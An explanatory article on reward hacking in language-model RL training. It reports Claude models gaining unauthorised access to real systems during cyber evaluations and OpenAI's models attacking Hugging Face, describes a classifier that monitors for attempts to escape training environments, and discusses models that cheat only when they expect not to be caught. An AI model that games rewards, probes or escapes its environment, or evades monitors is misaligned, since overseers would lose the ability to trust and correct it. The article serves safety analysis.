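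The third interruption followed the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and added a classifier, a model that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the environment. It designed the classifier so that training would not reward the model being trained for evading it. By the end of August most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

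Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic built simulations based on an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude and on another in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hacker-Opus behaved similarly in these simulations, but Anthropic's public models did not do so to the same degree. However, the company trained Hacker-Opus on environments chosen for their flaws, whereas a normal training run mixes such environments with many sound ones. Anthropic also says cheating in training was not the only cause.

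### Would better graders be enough?

Better graders help. The models that Jose and Stastny trained in a repaired version of their environment neither learned to cheat nor became more misaligned. Adding tests with 28, 97 and a few random numbers to the prime-divisor task would make returning 5 useless.

It would not remove shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's automated monitors missed some faulty environments and flagged others that human reviewers then dismissed as false alarms. A grader for good conduct can also be flawed, as the reward for honesty was. Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, presumably because a more capable model finds weaknesses that earlier models did not, so an environment that was sound for one model may not be sound for the next.

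Mowshowitz thinks developers could cut the share of flawed environments from 10% to 1% but never to zero. At 1%, a developer that bought 500,000 tasks would still have 5,000 flawed ones, and the model needs only a few successes to start learning from them.

A commenter replied that zero is unnecessary. If monitoring usually catches and penalises cheating, and the model can't tell which environments are safe to cheat in, then cheating doesn't raise its reward on average, much as policing deters theft without catching every thief. This is a sensible goal for training, but another commenter noted that a model could respond either by becoming honest or by cheating only when it expects to get away with it. Both kinds of model would earn the same rewards in a well-policed environment, so the grader could not distinguish them.
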